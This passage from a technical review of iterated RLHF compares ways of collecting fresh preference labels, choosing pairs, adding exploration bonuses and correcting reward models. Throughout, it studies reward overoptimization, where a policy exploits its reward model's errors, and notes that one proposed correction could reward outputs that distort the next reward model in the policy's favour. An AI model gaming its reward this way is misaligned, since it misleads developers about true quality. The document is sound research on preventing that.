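| Policy | Start partway towards the last policy | Steady improvement, but still behind restarting |
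| Policy | Continue from the last policy | No recovery after overoptimization |

Keeping all the labels worked best, and its advantage was visible by round two. It also takes the most computing time, because the reward model trains on a larger dataset in each round. Discarding old labels did less harm here than discarding old measurements in the engineering example, since the policies trained on only the latest labels still avoided the collapse.

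Keeping old reward models was a poor substitute for keeping old labels, at least with the smaller models. An average of four reward models also uses 4,000 labels, but each model was trained on only 1,000 of them. The round-one model's training data included no responses from a trained policy, yet its score counts as much as the others'.

Averaging also gives little protection against a single bad score. If four reward models score a response 1 and a fifth scores it 11, the average is 3 and the response looks attractive, even though the lowest score is still 1. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had tested both averaging and taking the lowest score in ordinary one-round RLHF. They trained five reward models on identical labels, changing only the random seed. Training the policy on the lowest of the five scores, with a small KL penalty,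 prevented overoptimization without any new labels.

Using several reward models in this way is a form of pessimism, like PET. It can give a developer some of the protection that relabelling offers, but it requires training a few more reward models and running all of them on every response during training. Coste and colleagues asked whether it would also help when a developer keeps collecting labels. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that it can, but only once the reward models are large enough, and it was no better than training one reward model on all the labels.

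### Why continued policies failed to recover

The choice of starting policy made the biggest difference. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in round two, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Another version used the same method of sampling labels but restarted the policy each round, and it improved in every round. The way they combined the labels therefore doesn't explain the failure.

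Wolf and colleagues explain that long training reduces the variety of a policy's responses. PPO can only strengthen responses that the policy still produces. If the policy now writes a sensible answer once in a million attempts, even a perfect reward model will hardly ever score one, so the new labels may correct the reward model without improving the policy.

They also tried a compromise, which mixes the parameters of the policy's previous starting point with those it reached by training:

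$$\text{new start} = (1-\eta)\,(\text{old start}) + \eta\,(\text{trained policy})$$

With $\eta = 0$, the policy returns to its original starting point, and with $\eta = 1$, it continues from where it finished. Intermediate values led to steady improvement on average but did not recover the runs that had overoptimized most. They worked much better with larger reward models, and Wolf and colleagues think they might match or outperform restarting after more rounds. Restarting discards what the policy had learned and limits its final performance.

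These failures don't contradict Gao and colleagues' prediction, which assumes that the same policy continues from round to round and that each round is short enough to end before the gold reward has fallen. Wolf and colleagues ran every round for the full 6,000 steps. In the numerical example, four rounds that each cover a distance of 12 would gain only 0.29 points in total, compared with 6.73 for four rounds of 3. The restarted policies don't test the formula either, because their distances don't accumulate across rounds. A proper test would continue the same policy through four short rounds, and neither group ran one.

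Continuing to train the same policy worked in NVIDIA's three-round experiment, but that policy had no learned reward model to exploit. A developer who does this probably needs to stop each round early, and needs an independent measure of quality to know when.

### Fresh labels or more labels

By round four, Wolf and colleagues had collected four times as many labels as in round one. How much of the improvement came from the new responses, and how much from the larger number of labels? The versions that restarted the policy allow a partial answer, because they trained the reward model on different amounts of data:

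| Version | Labels collected in total | Labels used to train the reward model | Who wrote the labelled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 1,000 | 1,000 | The starting model |
| Round four, latest labels | 4,000 | 1,000 | The policy from round three |
| Round four, sampled labels | 4,000 | 1,000 | The starting model and three later policies |
| Round four, all labels | 4,000 | 4,000 | The starting model and three later policies |
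| Not tested | 4,000 | 4,000 | The starting model |

The first two rows are the best evidence for fresh labels. Both reward models learned from 1,000 comparisons by the same judge, and both policies started from the same model and trained with the same settings. The important difference was whose responses the judge had seen, and only the policy in the first row collapsed. A collapse is a large effect, but this version had only four seeds, so the size of the benefit is less certain than for the others.

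The third and fourth rows show that quantity also matters. The labels in both rows came from the same four policies, and the version with four times as many labels did better. Sampling from all four rounds was only slightly better than using just the latest. Once the reward model had some labels on responses from a trained policy, more labels seem to have helped more than a wider mix of labels.

A developer can't tell from either comparison how to use 4,000 labels. The second row matches round one in training set size, but it required 3,000 more labels, which the final reward model never used. To measure the value of relabelling with the same number of labels, Wolf and colleagues would have had to run the version in the last row, with all 4,000 labels on the starting model's responses, and compare it with the fourth. They don't report doing so. It would have been fairly easy, since the labels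 come from a model and all four rounds together took about 35 hours per seed on a single processor, plus about 18 hours for scoring.

The missing run is especially important because the first round had so few labels. If 1,000 comparisons are too few to train a useful reward model, 4,000 from any policy might bring a large improvement. Anthropic matched the number of labels in 2022, but its newer dataset also differed in other ways.

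Coste and colleagues' experiment is the closest substitute. They used the same gold judge and built one of their reward models on the same small Pythia model. They collected labels only on responses from the starting model, for up to 46,000 prompts, more than eleven times Wolf and colleagues' full budget. When they reversed a quarter of the labels at random, a policy trained on a single reward model still overoptimized unless the KL penalty had a weight of 0.2, and that weight considerably lowered the final gold score.

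So a much larger set of old labels didn't remove the problem. This makes it less likely that quantity alone explains the improvement by round four, but the two experiments are too different to settle the question. Coste and colleagues used a policy more than three times as large and trained it for half as many steps. They also added wrong labels, which made each comparison less informative, whereas Wolf and colleagues used the judge's labels without added errors.

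### What a consistent judge leaves out

The simulation did not include the inconsistency of human raters, who contradict each other and themselves. Gao and colleagues had tried sampling their gold judge's labels with probabilities based on its scores, so that either response in a close pair could be preferred, but found the results noisier.

Dubois and colleagues found that this kind of consistency can change the conclusions. When they asked GPT-4 to compare responses using a single prompt, it agreed with human raters 65% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 66% of the time. Yet training on its labels gave qualitatively different results from training on human labels, especially for overoptimization. They replaced the single prompt with a pool of 13 simulated raters, which used different models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of the choices at random. Wolf and colleagues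 took their prompts and judge from this toolkit but didn't use its simulated disagreement.

Random reversals are a crude imitation of human raters. When a quarter of choices are reversed, a response that the judge would always prefer wins only 75% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1.1 points in the Bradley-Terry formula. The reversal rate is the same for obvious and very close choices, but real raters are more reliable on obvious ones, as OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project showed.

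This difference could matter most in later rounds. As training makes a policy's responses more alike, human labels become less reliable, but a gold judge still picks the better of two nearly identical responses. The simulation may therefore overstate how much a developer would learn from the third or fourth batch of human labels. It may also understate the benefit of keeping old labels, because a larger dataset averages out more of the raters' mistakes. Wolf and colleagues' gains levelled off after three rounds with perfectly consistent labels, and could level off sooner with human raters.

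The judge's standards also stayed the same in every round. If the raters change during a project, as they did at Anthropic, a reward model trained on all the labels may have to fit two standards, and keeping every label might no longer be the best choice.

Finally, the same judge supplied the labels and scored the finished policies, so label error was zero by definition. But this judge is also a reward model trained on a limited set of human preferences, so it can misjudge unfamiliar responses. If it overrated an odd style of writing that appears only at a KL distance of 200, training on its labels would make each new reward model overrate that style too, and the experiment would record the result as an improvement.

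## Choosing which outputs to label

Wolf and colleagues had their gold judge label one pair of responses to each instruction, without checking whether the reward model would learn anything from that pair. A developer can instead sample many responses from the policy and get a label for only the most informative pair. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind combined this idea with almost continuous collection of new labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000.

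### An update after every 64 labels

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained to imitate example responses but not trained on preferences. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices provided the labels. It scored two responses, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and sampled the winner using that probability. Its labels on close pairs were therefore inconsistent, as human labels are.

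The prompts covered writing, coding, maths, summarisation and other tasks. Asghari and colleagues used 200,000 for training, with one label each, 1,000 for tuning and another 1,000 for the final evaluation. They compared four methods:

| Method | Who wrote the labelled responses | How the researchers chose each pair | When they updated the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | At random | After collecting all the labels |
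| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | At random | Each round, restarting from the original models |
| Online | The current policy | Two of 16 responses at random | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The current policy | The most informative two of 16 responses | After every 64 labels |

Periodic training is iterated RLHF, much like Anthropic's weekly cycle. According to Asghari and colleagues, shorter rounds work better, but retraining the reward model and policy from scratch each time soon takes too much compute. Their two online methods instead adjust the existing models slightly after each batch.

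The policy learns from more pairs than the simulated rater has labelled. In each update, it trains on the labelled pairs and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses to each prompt. It then trains on high- and low-scoring responses to another 64 prompts, with no new labels. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its recent versions.

### A small addition to the training signal

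Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then collapsed, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". They prevented this with a small change to the signal that tells the policy how much more or less likely to make a response:

$$\text{signal for } y_1 = p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would prefer $y_1$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that they call an affirmative nudge. Suppose $p = 0.7$. Without the nudge, the better response gets a signal of +0.2 and the worse one gets −0.2. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a value chosen here for illustration, the signals become +0.22 and −0.18. If $p = 0.5$, both responses get +0.02 instead of zero.

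Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but don't explain why. It may work because even winning responses can become less likely during training, as they did in Google DeepMind's 2024 comparison of online and offline training. A small upward push on every sampled response would counteract this decline.

They also tried two simpler remedies without the nudge: going back to a version of the policy from before the collapse, and lowering the learning rate. Both gave lower win rates than training with the nudge.

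### Two pairs with the same expected scores

To find informative pairs, the researchers estimated the reward model's uncertainty by adding 100 small networks to it, each scoring every response separately. Each network combines a fixed random part with a part trained on the labels. Because the random parts differ, the networks' scores differ at first, and training brings them together only where the labels provide enough evidence. Together, the networks add well under 5% to the model's parameters.

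For each prompt, the method considers every pair among the 16 responses and chooses the one with the largest

$$\operatorname{Var}_z\big[p_z(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\big],$$

where $p_z$ is the preference probability according to network $z$. Take an example with four networks and two possible pairs:

| Network | Scores for pair A | Chance that the first response wins | Scores for pair B | Chance that the first response wins |
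|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 50% | 2 and 0 | 88% |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 50% | 2 and 0 | 88% |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 50% | 0 and 2 | 12% |
| 4 | 1 and 1 | 50% | 0 and 2 | 12% |
| Average | 1 and 1 | 50% | 1 and 1 | 50% |
| Variance of the chance | | 0 | | 0.145 |

An ordinary reward model that reported only the average scores would predict, for both pairs, that the rater is equally likely to choose either response. But the networks agree that the responses in pair A are equally good, so a label on that pair would be nearly random and would teach the model very little. A label on pair B would help show which networks are right. If the rater prefers the first response, networks 1 and 2 become about seven times as credible as networks 3 and 4.

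Asghari and colleagues give a real example of a prompt to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of outputs with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so labeling it would train the reward model on which reading of the comment is right.

### What produced the tenfold saving

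The researchers measured quality by win rate, the average probability that the simulated rater would prefer the trained policy's response to the starting model's. On the 1,000 evaluation prompts, information-directed training with fewer than 20,000 labels reached the win rate of offline training with 200,000. The same simulated rater supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the result doesn't show that human raters would notice the same improvement or that the method would save as many human labels.

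The tenfold saving also comes from comparing offline training with all the changes combined. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates of all four methods but don't list the values, so readers can't tell exactly how much each change contributes to the saving. The comparisons still give separate evidence about some of the changes.

| Comparison | What differed |
|---|---|
| Offline and periodic | Whether later policies wrote some of the labelled responses |
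| Periodic and online | How often the models were updated, the nudge, and which pairs the policy trained on |
| Online with and without the nudge | Stability of training |
| Online and information-directed | How the researchers chose the pairs to label |

The first comparison is good evidence for fresh labelling. Periodic training did much better than offline training, and both methods used the same number of labels from the same source and restarted from the same models. This makes the comparison close to the run missing from Wolf and colleagues' experiment. But periodic training first updated the policy after 25,600 labels, so the comparison provides little evidence about the benefit of fresh labels below 20,000.

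Online training did better again, but fresher labels can't explain all of the improvement because other parts of the training also changed. For example, the online policy trained on the best and worst of 16 responses, while the offline and periodic policies trained on random pairs. The nudge was clearly necessary for good results over a long run. The reward model was too, since the best version the researchers could build without one did only a little better than offline training.

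Information-directed training, which chose the pair of responses with the highest variance, brought a further large improvement over online training, which chose two at random. The benefit of choosing pairs is easier to isolate because both methods drew the same number of responses from the current policy and updated the main reward model in the same way. The information-directed version had a slightly more complex output layer, but adding that layer to the other methods didn't help them.

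### From 200,000 labels to a billion

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method with 1 million labels would match offline training with 1 billion, a thousandfold saving. Nobody has run either experiment. The prediction comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rates:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. A larger $b$ means the win rate approaches 100% faster as labels accumulate.

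Going from 20,000 to 1 million labels multiplies the new method's label count by 50, while going from 200,000 to 1 billion multiplies the offline count by 5,000. For both matches to hold, the fitted slope $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, 1 million labels would match about 230 million offline labels, not 1 billion, so a modest error in the fitted slopes can change the prediction by a factor of about four.

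The curve also assumes that both methods keep improving towards a 100% win rate. It doesn't allow for a 9-billion-parameter model reaching the limit of its ability, or for further training making the policy worse. The tenfold saving is much better supported, but other researchers will find it hard to check because the paper deliberately omits details needed to reproduce it.

### Rewarding unfamiliar responses

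Choosing among 16 responses helps little if the policy almost never generates a good one. A response that it generates once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6% chance of appearing among the 16. Exploration bonuses change what the policy generates by rewarding it for unfamiliar responses.

The simplest version uses a count. In *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the policy to maximise

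$$-L_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right],$$

where $N(x,y)$ is how often response $y$ to prompt $x$ has already appeared in the data, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With $\lambda = 1$, a new response earns a bonus of 1, a response seen three times earns 0.5, and one seen 99 times earns 0.1.

Language models rarely write exactly the same long response twice, so almost every true count would be zero or one. Bai, Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate counts with a small network. Each time a response appears, they train the network to predict a new set of random targets, each +1 or −1. For a response seen once, the network can learn the targets exactly, and their average square is 1. For a response seen four times with different targets, it does best by predicting their averages, whose expected square is 1/4.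 The size of the network's output can therefore be used to estimate the count, and similar responses can share a count.

The researchers ran three rounds on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In each round, the latest policy wrote one new response per prompt. PairRM, a small fixed judge, ranked it with two responses already in the dataset, and the policy trained on the best and worst. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval:

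| Round | Zephyr-7B, online DPO | Zephyr-7B, with the bonus | Llama-3-8B, online DPO | Llama-3-8B, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 26.4% | 30.9% | 33.7% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 27.2% | 33.9% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% | 35.5% |

The policies trained with the bonus were ahead in every round. Much of their lead may come from the bonus's direct effect on training, and better data probably doesn't explain it. In the first round, both methods trained on responses from the same starting model, so the bonus could not yet have affected those responses. Zephyr's lead was already 5.9 points in that round and had shrunk to 4.7 by the third. Llama's lead didn't grow either.

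In Zephyr's last round, the average response grew from 1,655 to 1,739 characters, and the length-adjusted win rate fell slightly. Bai, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bonus may favour longer responses because they differ from earlier ones, which does not necessarily make them better.

Some exploration bonuses don't reward unfamiliar responses. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that one common formulation has no effect under the usual KL penalty. Under some other penalties, it favours responses that the starting model already writes often. Their corrected bonuses raised a Mistral model's win rate against its starting model from 78.4% to between 79.7% and 81.0%.

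The gains were larger on maths problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. Li and colleagues trained on 12,000 such problems, using a program to check the answers. On the AIME 2025 competition, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 23% with DPO to between 28% and 29% with the corrected bonuses. Policies that try varied approaches also tend to score higher on this measure, so the result doesn't show that single answers became more reliable by the same amount.

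*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a bonus can broaden the data. Its bonus is larger for pairs that differ in ways earlier comparisons seldom covered. Coverage rose from 0.73 with online DPO to 0.81 with the bonus, on a scale where 1 means the collected pairs vary equally in every direction measured. The win rate on AlpacaEval after three rounds rose from 36.1% to 41.6%.

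### When random choices are enough

A policy's own responses may already be varied enough that special exploration methods add little. Some theory suggests that an exploration bonus is unnecessary under a KL penalty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports only slightly worse results without one in small simulations with six possible responses.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and active pair selection in online DPO, using language models with up to 7 billion parameters and the same number of labels for both methods. Several reward models and models from the GPT-5 family served as judges, and each also measured the final win rates.

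Active selection rarely helped. On harmlessness prompts, with Skywork (a strong reward model) as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B beat its starting model in 77% of comparisons after random selection and 73% after active selection. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B won 85% after random selection and 66% after active selection.

The two studies used very different selection rules, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Oh and colleagues first chose prompts where the policy's responses were least predictable, then chose the pairs with the largest gap between the policy's implied rewards. This rule favours pairs that the policy already ranks confidently, whereas Google DeepMind's favours pairs on which its networks disagree. In the four-network example, pair B has an average gap of zero, so a rule based on the gap would skip the most informative pair. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that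 they tested only one active method.

In the same study, active selection took 20 times as long per update, at 181 seconds instead of 9. This is a strong objection when an AI judge can label any pair cheaply. If people supply the labels, their time may cost far more than the extra computing.

Active selection seemed to prevent some training failures. When Gemma-2B was trained with Beaver, a reward model for safety, random selection lowered its average score on general ability tests by 9.6 percentage points, while active selection left it almost unchanged. Each method was run only three times, and the results of random selection varied enormously, so a few failed runs could account for the difference.

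### Saving labels is different from preventing overoptimization

Label efficiency, the number of labels a method needs to reach a given quality, doesn't show whether the policy will overoptimize. One method can reach a 70% win rate with very few labels and still get worse if training continues, while another may need ten times as many labels to reach 70% but never get worse.

In their main results, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure label efficiency by plotting the win rate against the number of labels. They don't plot it against the reward model's score or the policy's KL distance from its starting point. For offline training, they also report the best version of the policy from each run, so the comparison doesn't show any later decline. The collapse without the nudge might have been due to overoptimization or unstable training. Plotting the reward model's score during the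 collapse would help distinguish the two.

The studies of exploration bonuses also mostly report final win rates. Oh and colleagues come closer to measuring overoptimization because they also tested general ability. In one run with Gemma-2B as the policy and Beaver as the judge, the average response length fell from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet Beaver preferred the policy to its starting model more than 70% of the time. Beaver had labelled the policy's current responses throughout the run, so fresh labels from the same judge did not prevent the collapse.

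Choosing pairs by disagreement could reduce overoptimization if the reward model is uncertain about the responses it overrates. It won't help if all 100 networks have learned the same mistake. If they all score a long wrong answer far above a short right one, the variance for that pair is close to zero, and the method will choose another pair to label. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, so random selection would still have a 1 in 120 chance of choosing this one.

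## When retraining the reward model fails to correct it

Retraining can leave a reward model wrong about the outputs that matter even when every new label is correct. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, use the term "alignment collapse" for a loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the policy's outputs doesn't stop it. This failure depends on how flexible the reward model is and which data it keeps, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Wolf and colleagues' simulation, where most versions improved over the rounds.

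### The policy moves first

Gauthier and colleagues treat iterated RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The policy moves first, and its parameters $\theta$ determine the responses that become the reward model's training data. Retraining then sets the reward model's parameters to $\phi^*(\theta)$, which minimise its loss $L(\theta,\phi)$ on those data.

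The policy's objective $J$, its reward minus the KL penalty, therefore depends on $\theta$ in two ways. A change in the policy changes the responses, and it also changes the reward model that will score later responses. The chain rule adds the two effects:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

PPO and other standard methods compute only $\partial J/\partial\theta$, which treats the current reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the omitted part of the gradient the parameter-steering term.

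To find $d\phi^*/d\theta$, they use the fact that the slope of the reward model's loss is zero at its minimum. A small change in the policy moves the minimum, but the slope must be zero at the new minimum too. The two contributions to the change in slope therefore cancel:

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \phi^2}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \phi\,\partial\theta} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \phi^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \phi\,\partial\theta}$$

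The reward model changes a lot if the policy's new responses strongly affect its parameters and the rest of the loss only weakly constrains them.

The engineering example can show what the missing term does. The policy's output is a number x from 0 to 10, and its true quality is x(10 − x). The reward model predicts this quality as wx, where w is its only adjustable parameter, and a penalty of x²/8 stands in for the KL penalty. The label source measures the current output's quality without error, and retraining sets w to 10 − x, which makes the prediction for that output exactly right.

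At x = 2, w is 8. Standard training follows the slope w − x/4, which is 7.5, so it raises x. As x rises, retraining lowers w. If both change in small steps, they settle at x = 8 and w = 2, where the slope is zero.

The steering term is −x, because raising x by 1 lowers w by 1, and each point of w adds x to the policy's reward. At x = 8, the term would push the policy strongly toward lower x. With the term included, the policy settles at x = 4.4 instead.

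| Training | Final x | Predicted quality | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model frozen at w = 8 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Reward model retrained, steering term left out | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Reward model retrained, steering term included | 4.4 | 24.7 | 24.7 |

### How correct labels leave an error in place

At x = 8, the reward model's predicted quality of 16 matches the label source's measurement, so retraining on more labels for this output would change nothing. But the reward model also predicts that lowering x to 7 would reduce quality to 14, when quality would actually rise to 21. The policy's next step depends on predictions about neighbouring outputs, which nobody has labelled since the reward model last changed.

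Gauthier and colleagues prove a similar result for outputs with many dimensions, again with a linear reward model and exact measurements. Suppose only correctness matters, but the reward model starts by giving correctness and length equal weight. The policy then increases both equally. Every labelled output has equal amounts of both, so the labels can't be used to tell which one produced the quality. In the theorem, the policy never leaves this initial direction and goes past the best point along it.

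The paper's abstract describes feedback that "reinforces the very errors it exploits". This overstates the problem in the example, where retraining corrects the prediction for the current output and does much better than a frozen reward model. An appendix describes a different problem, in which the reward model corrects one overrated region but the policy has already moved to another. In both cases the correction is incomplete, but the original error doesn't necessarily grow.

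The result also depends on the reward model's form and data. A curved reward model that had kept exact measurements at x = 2, 5 and 8 would find the peak. In Gauthier and colleagues' theory, the reward model learns only from the current policy's outputs, whereas Anthropic kept its older comparisons, and Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping every label. The derivation also assumes that each policy has a single best reward model, which requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction. The researchers checked this condition at 81 points during a simulation, and it failed at all of them.

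The steering term may not always improve outputs. It helps in the example because retraining makes the reward model right about whatever the policy produces, so the policy can't gain from an overrated output for long. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so this argument doesn't carry over directly to preference labels. Gauthier and colleagues derive a steering term for comparisons too, but they don't prove that it improves true quality in general. They also note that the exact term gives a bonus to outputs that push the reward model towards overrating them. A policy trained with it might therefore write responses that distort the next reward model in its favour.

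### Foresighted policy optimization in ten dimensions

The remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an approximation of the steering term to the policy's objective. The exact term requires inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter of the reward model. The approximation asks only how training on an output would change that output's own score. If the reward model learns from measurements of true quality $U$, this gives

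$$-\big(r(y)-U(y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\big\|^2,$$

where the last factor measures how strongly the score of output $y$ responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. Overrated outputs get a penalty and underrated ones get a bonus.

In their main simulation, each output was a list of ten numbers. The ideal output $y^*$ was 2.5 for the first two and 0 for the rest, with true quality

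$$U(y) = 10\,e^{-0.2\,\|y-y^*\|^2}.$$

Quality falls from 8.2 at a distance of 1 from the ideal to 1.7 at a distance of 3. The reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 training steps and produced five new outputs for measurement. The reward model then trained on a buffer of the latest 50 measurements, from only the last ten rounds.

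The standard and FPO policies both moved towards the ideal at first. The standard policy then drifted away, while the FPO policy settled close to it. The results were similar across five random seeds.

FPO had an important advantage because its correction contains $U$, the true quality of the policy's outputs. The FPO policy used this information at every training step, while the standard policy could learn about quality only through the reward model. The simulation shows that this extra information can prevent the failure, but a developer who could measure true quality this often would have much less need for a reward model.

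Gauthier and colleagues also varied the reward model and its buffer, using standard training throughout:

| Reward model | Measurements kept | Result of standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 32 units | Latest 50 | Stayed far from the ideal |
| Two layers of 256 units | Latest 50 | Collapse largely disappeared |
| Two layers of 32 units | Latest 1 or latest 500 | No consistent improvement |
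| Two layers of 32 units | All | Approached the ideal |

Two of these policies largely avoided collapse even though none used the steering term, so leaving it out isn't enough to cause the failure. The small network did well when it could train on the full history, so its size alone wasn't the problem either. It failed when it kept losing its older measurements, and even 500 measurements covered only the last 100 of 4,000 rounds.

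### A small test with Llama

Gauthier and colleagues then tested FPO on a policy that started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight responses of up to 32 tokens to one prompt. Standard iterated RLHF trained it to imitate the response with the highest reward. A frozen copy of the starting model wrote another response for comparison and labelled the pair. The reward model, based on the small language model DeBERTa-v3-base, then trained on that pair.

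The researchers trained only the reward model's final layer, so retraining could change the weights on the frozen layers' features but couldn't create new ones. The reward model was therefore linear in a fixed set of features, which is close to the case where the theorem predicts failure. Retraining all the layers might correct the reward model better.

Two versions of FPO were tested. The relaxed version used the label source's judgement of all eight candidates to identify those the reward model overrated. The lookahead version needed no extra judgements. It treated a response as overrated if the reward model's latest update had reduced that response's lead over the comparison response. This estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time.

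Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the finished policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that often invite false answers:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

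The relaxed version's lead is clear, but it used 4,000 judgements of candidate responses in addition to the 500 labels that each reward model received. The lookahead version is the fairer test, and it won on only 30% of all questions, lost on 25% and tied on the rest. The researchers report a p-value of 0.029 for this result from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. They trained each policy once, so these tests don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

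Some of the relaxed version's wins may come from caution, because it often declined to answer and the judge was instructed to penalize confident false statements. When asked to complete the name of the United Arab Emirates, it responded that it had no information, while the standard policy answered correctly. All three policies scored about 49% on general knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark.

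The label source and the final judge also used different standards. The label source selected the response to which it assigned a higher probability, word by word, with no check for factual accuracy. The TruthfulQA results therefore don't directly measure how much FPO reduced reward-model error. They also don't show whether the standard policy collapsed, because the researchers didn't compare it with the starting model.

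Gauthier and colleagues show that standard iterated RLHF can perform worse than a corrected version. They don't show that retraining the reward model fails to help, because none of their experiments includes a policy trained with a frozen reward model.

### Instability without a reward model

Repeated training can also go wrong when there is no reward model to exploit. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse repeated IPO training with exact knowledge of the raters' preferences. This is like having unlimited fresh labels with no errors. If $\pi_t(i)$ is the probability of response $i$ in round $t$, the next policy is

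$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \;\propto\; \pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\;e^{\,p_t(i)/\tau}.$$

Here $p_t(i)$ is the probability that a rater prefers response $i$ to one drawn from the sampling mixture. A share $\lambda$ of that mixture comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The constant $\alpha$ sets how far the reference model is updated toward the policy each round, from 0 (the reference stays fixed) to 1 (the reference is replaced every round), and $\tau$ is the weight on the KL penalty.

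If raters prefer the first of two responses 60% of the time, $p_t$ is 0.1 higher for that response, whatever the sampling mixture. With $\tau = 0.5$, each round multiplies the reference policy's odds in favour of the first response by e^0.2, or about 1.22. If both responses start out equally likely and the reference stays fixed, the first response's probability rises to 55% and stays there. If the current policy becomes the new reference every round, the probability reaches 88% after 10 rounds and more than 99.99% after 50.

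Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of concentration occurs whenever the preferences form a sufficiently consistent ranking. Keeping some weight on a fixed reference limits the concentration but doesn't remove it. In the example, with $\alpha = 0.9$, the final probability of the response that most raters prefer is 88%. Because the policy ends up favouring that response, this isn't overoptimization. But the 40% of raters who prefer the other response would rarely or never see it.

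Preferences can also form a cycle, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. As the policy shifts towards A, C wins more comparisons. Once it has shifted towards C, B does better, and so on. If each preference in the cycle holds with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, the even mixture of the three responses is unstable when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2} > 1.$$

With 80% preferences ($a = 0.3$) and all samples from the current policy, training with a fixed reference oscillates when $\tau$ is below 0.17. With $\alpha = 0.9$, it oscillates when $\tau$ is below 0.40, and with $\alpha = 1$, it oscillates at every value of $\tau$. A developer can make training more stable with a stronger KL penalty, a fixed reference or some samples from an older source, but each of these also slows the policy's response to new labels.

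Chen and colleagues tested the theory on human ratings, using groups of four responses from HelpSteer. They compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality and turned the scores into preference probabilities. This gave 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 with a consistent ranking. Over 3,000 rounds, a larger $\alpha$ or a larger $\lambda/\tau$ generally increased oscillation in the cyclic cases and concentration in the ranked ones.

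The experiment applied the formula to these preferences and did not train a language model. Choosing a quality at random for each pair also helps create cycles, so the 118 cases don't show how often real raters have cyclic preferences. NVIDIA replaced the reference model with the policy in each of three rounds, and the policy kept improving, but three rounds may be too few for these effects to appear.

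### Loops without outside labels

Loops without outside labels have had mixed results, but they don't always fail quickly. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several responses to each prompt, judge them itself and train on its own judgments with DPO. Over three rounds, the model improved at both following instructions and judging responses. The final version beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard.

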